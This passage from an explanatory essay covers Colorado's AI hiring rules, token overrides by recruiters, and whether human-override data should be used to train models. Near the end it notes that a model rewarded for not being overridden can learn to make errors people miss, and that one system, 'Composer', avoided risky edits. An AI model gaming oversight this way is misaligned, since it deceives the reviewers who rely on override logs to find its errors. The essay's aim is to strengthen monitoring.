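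The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that explain how to apply this test. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that a candidate's score, ranking or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer "made a decision that was not consistent with" the output also counts.

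In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the wider review can probably rebut it. A manager who simply hires the top-scoring candidate has no such evidence to offer.

The presumption helps decide whether the law covers the tool's use, not whether anyone discriminated. If the law applies, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the tool played. A candidate who asks for human review should get a result within 45 days, and AI may not assist the reviewer. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

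The legal position was still unsettled in early December. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, and says a court order has put enforcement on hold. The order comes from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's earlier AI law. According to the law firm Proskauer, the order of 27 April bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules for the earlier law or any replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) says the pause protects companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to the end of those 14 days.

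It is less clear that the pause covers the new law. Staney treats the new law as covered, but the Denver Gazette described the pause as applying to alleged violations of the 2024 law, which the new law replaces. The order refers to replacement legislation, which somewhat supports Staney's reading.

### Objections to the presumption

Under the October draft of the rules, the presumption applied if the decision was also "consistent with" the output. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw says a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to review cases.

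Agreement is poor evidence of influence. In the blind-decision example, operators accepted 950 outputs but had already reached the same answer in 860 of those cases. The adopted wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the employer reviewed the output and does not mention agreement. That would answer part of this objection, but careful employers would still have to prove that they were careful. It is reasonable to put that burden on them because a rejected candidate cannot know what else the recruiter read or how long the decision took.

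EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations criticised the rules from the opposite side, asking for stronger ones. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) had noted that one of the two standards proposed in August would make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the law. That standard allowed an output to count as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw welcomed the standard's use in the October draft. Other business groups wanted more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

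Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* also leaves out some tools that people cannot easily override. It excludes the use of a tool to summarise information for human review if the tool doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that omits a candidate's best job could still affect the decision, but the reviewer would have no recommendation to reject, so there would be no override to record.

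### Token overrides

If disagreeing with the AI counts as evidence of human oversight, an override has legal value whether or not it was right. Suppose a recruiter handles 1,000 recommendations, 90% of them correct, and rejects a random 5% to look independent. On average, 45 of the 50 overrides will replace a correct recommendation and 5 will replace a wrong one. If each case has two possible answers, the tactic adds a net 40 mistakes, yet the recruiter's log looks like evidence of active oversight.

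How much the employer gains from token overrides depends on how the attorney general and the courts read the rule. If an override counts only as evidence about the candidate concerned, rejecting the tool's advice for one person does not help rebut the presumption for the next. This reading seems sensible, because if a tool recommended someone and the recruiter turned them down anyway, the recommendation probably did not cause the rejection. Employers would have a reason to make token overrides only if they could use a general pattern of disagreement to defend decisions in which they followed the tool.

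The other evidence on the list better shows whether a review was real, though an employer can still invent a record of time spent. A blind decision is harder to fake if the software saves it with a time stamp before revealing the score. One of the standards proposed in August listed this kind of record as evidence against material influence. Crenshaw describes the October draft as accepting "other contemporaneous evidence", which could include such a record.

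An independent decision may still be a bad one. For example, some decisions in the European Commission experiment reflected a preference for one nationality. Colorado's presumption was not designed to test decision quality, so an organisation that satisfies it still needs to adjudicate a sample of cases.

When rejected candidates request a human review, the reviewer works without AI assistance, so these reviews could provide some of that evidence. But the candidates who request one are not a random sample. If 30 of 1,000 rejected candidates ask for a review and six succeed, the 20% success rate is weak evidence about the other 970. Some may have known they were unqualified, while others may not have understood that they could ask.

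Monitoring instructions under the new law may not fill this gap. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require developers to explain how customers can monitor a tool, including by analysing aggregate data "as appropriate". An organisation could collect aggregate data, including an override rate, and still know nothing about the errors its staff accepted.

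### Other tests of human review

California's privacy regulations for automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but they apply only to tools that substantially replace human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a tool falls outside this definition if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. None of these conditions depends on how often the person disagrees with the tool.

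This avoids giving token overrides legal value, but a regulator still has to work out whether the analysis took place. In Colorado, the law can cover a tool that only assists a decision, even when the person deciding is competent and has full authority.

EU data protection guidelines from 2018 take a similar approach to California's, requiring more than token involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its guidance on AI, the UK information regulator focuses more on the pattern of reviewers' responses. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. This makes frequent agreement a reason to ask for evidence, which seems better than treating either agreement or disagreement as proof.

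### Whether monitoring data should also train the model

Once an organisation has paid people to find a system's errors, its developers will want to use those errors for training. Suppose 400 of System A's 800 errors are obvious and operators catch 70% of them, while the other 400 are subtle and operators catch 5%. Developers then train a new version on the overrides, and it makes 90% fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones.

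| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious errors | 400 | 40 |
| Subtle errors | 400 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 48 |
| Errors missed | 500 | 392 |

The argument for training on the overrides is that 108 more people get the right result. Excluding them from training would leave a known fault in place, and clean test data would do little for the people that fault harmed. Corrections of real errors may also be too scarce to reserve for testing, since a hospital with three examples of a dangerous mistake needs them to repair the system.

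The argument against is that training has made the override log a worse guide to the remaining errors. The number of errors operators corrected fell by 84%, but total errors fell by only 45% and missed errors by 22%. Operators used to catch more than a third of the errors and now catch about one in nine, though they are no less careful. If training had also created 200 new subtle errors, operators would have missed 582 errors in total, more than before training, and caught only 58. The system would still look much better judged by the override log.

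This is more likely when a model is rewarded for not being overridden, because it can earn that reward by making errors that people do not notice. Training on adjudicated answers is safer, since the reward then depends on the reviewers' judgement. But the adjudicated cases can no longer serve as a fair test, because the model may do well on them without doing better on new ones. Monitoring also has to include measures that the training does not reward, such as the editing rate, which revealed that Composer was avoiding risky edits.

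A test is not fully independent if developers use its cases to choose between models, even if no model trained on those cases. If they try 20 equally good versions on the same 400 cases and release the one with the highest score, luck could make that version look a percentage point or two better than it is.

### Keeping some disagreements for evaluation

Organisations don't have to choose one use for all their data. They can keep some disagreements out of training until newer cases have replaced them. For a system that handles 10,000 cases a month, this could work as follows:

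1. Before showing any outputs, the software randomly assigns 10% of patients or customers to an evaluation group. It assigns people instead of individual cases, so that near-identical records from one person don't end up in both training and testing.
2. Reviewers who cannot see the output or the operator's response judge all of the group's overrides, about 50 a month, and a random 400 of its acceptances.
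3. For a small part of the group, operators record a blind decision first. The organisation measures responses to planted errors separately and uses them for neither training nor the estimate of the system's error rate.
4. A team that does not train the model holds the individual cases and gives developers only the overall results.
5. After three months, the old cases move into the training data and newer ones take over as the test.

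With System A's error rate, the monthly estimate would be accurate to within about 2.2 percentage points, almost as good as if reviewers had judged all 500 overrides. Developers could still train immediately on about 270 of the 300 errors that operators caught, and on the other 30 three months later.

Dangerous errors need an exception, because protecting a test does not justify leaving a fault that could kill a patient. The evaluation team can describe the fault to developers immediately and let them look for examples in the training data. If there are none, the team should hand over the case. The next month's sample will show whether the repair worked on patients new to the model.

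At ten minutes per case, the arrangement takes about 75 hours of review a month, not counting blind decisions. That may be reasonable for a bank or a large hospital. A small clinic with 200 cases a month could not estimate its error rate very precisely even if it reviewed every case. It would have to pool results with other clinics or rely on its supplier, which has an interest in favourable figures.

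Researchers have tested several parts of this design. The Clover study tested planted errors, but only on students. The trials of bail advice and of Penda's clinical tool compared decisions with and without AI during real work, but neither used blind decisions as a permanent check on staff. Random sampling is a well-established statistical method, but its accuracy here depends on whether reviewers can recognise errors. No published study seems to have tested the full design, including whether a three-month delay keeps enough independent evidence to reveal faults that training has made harder to notice.
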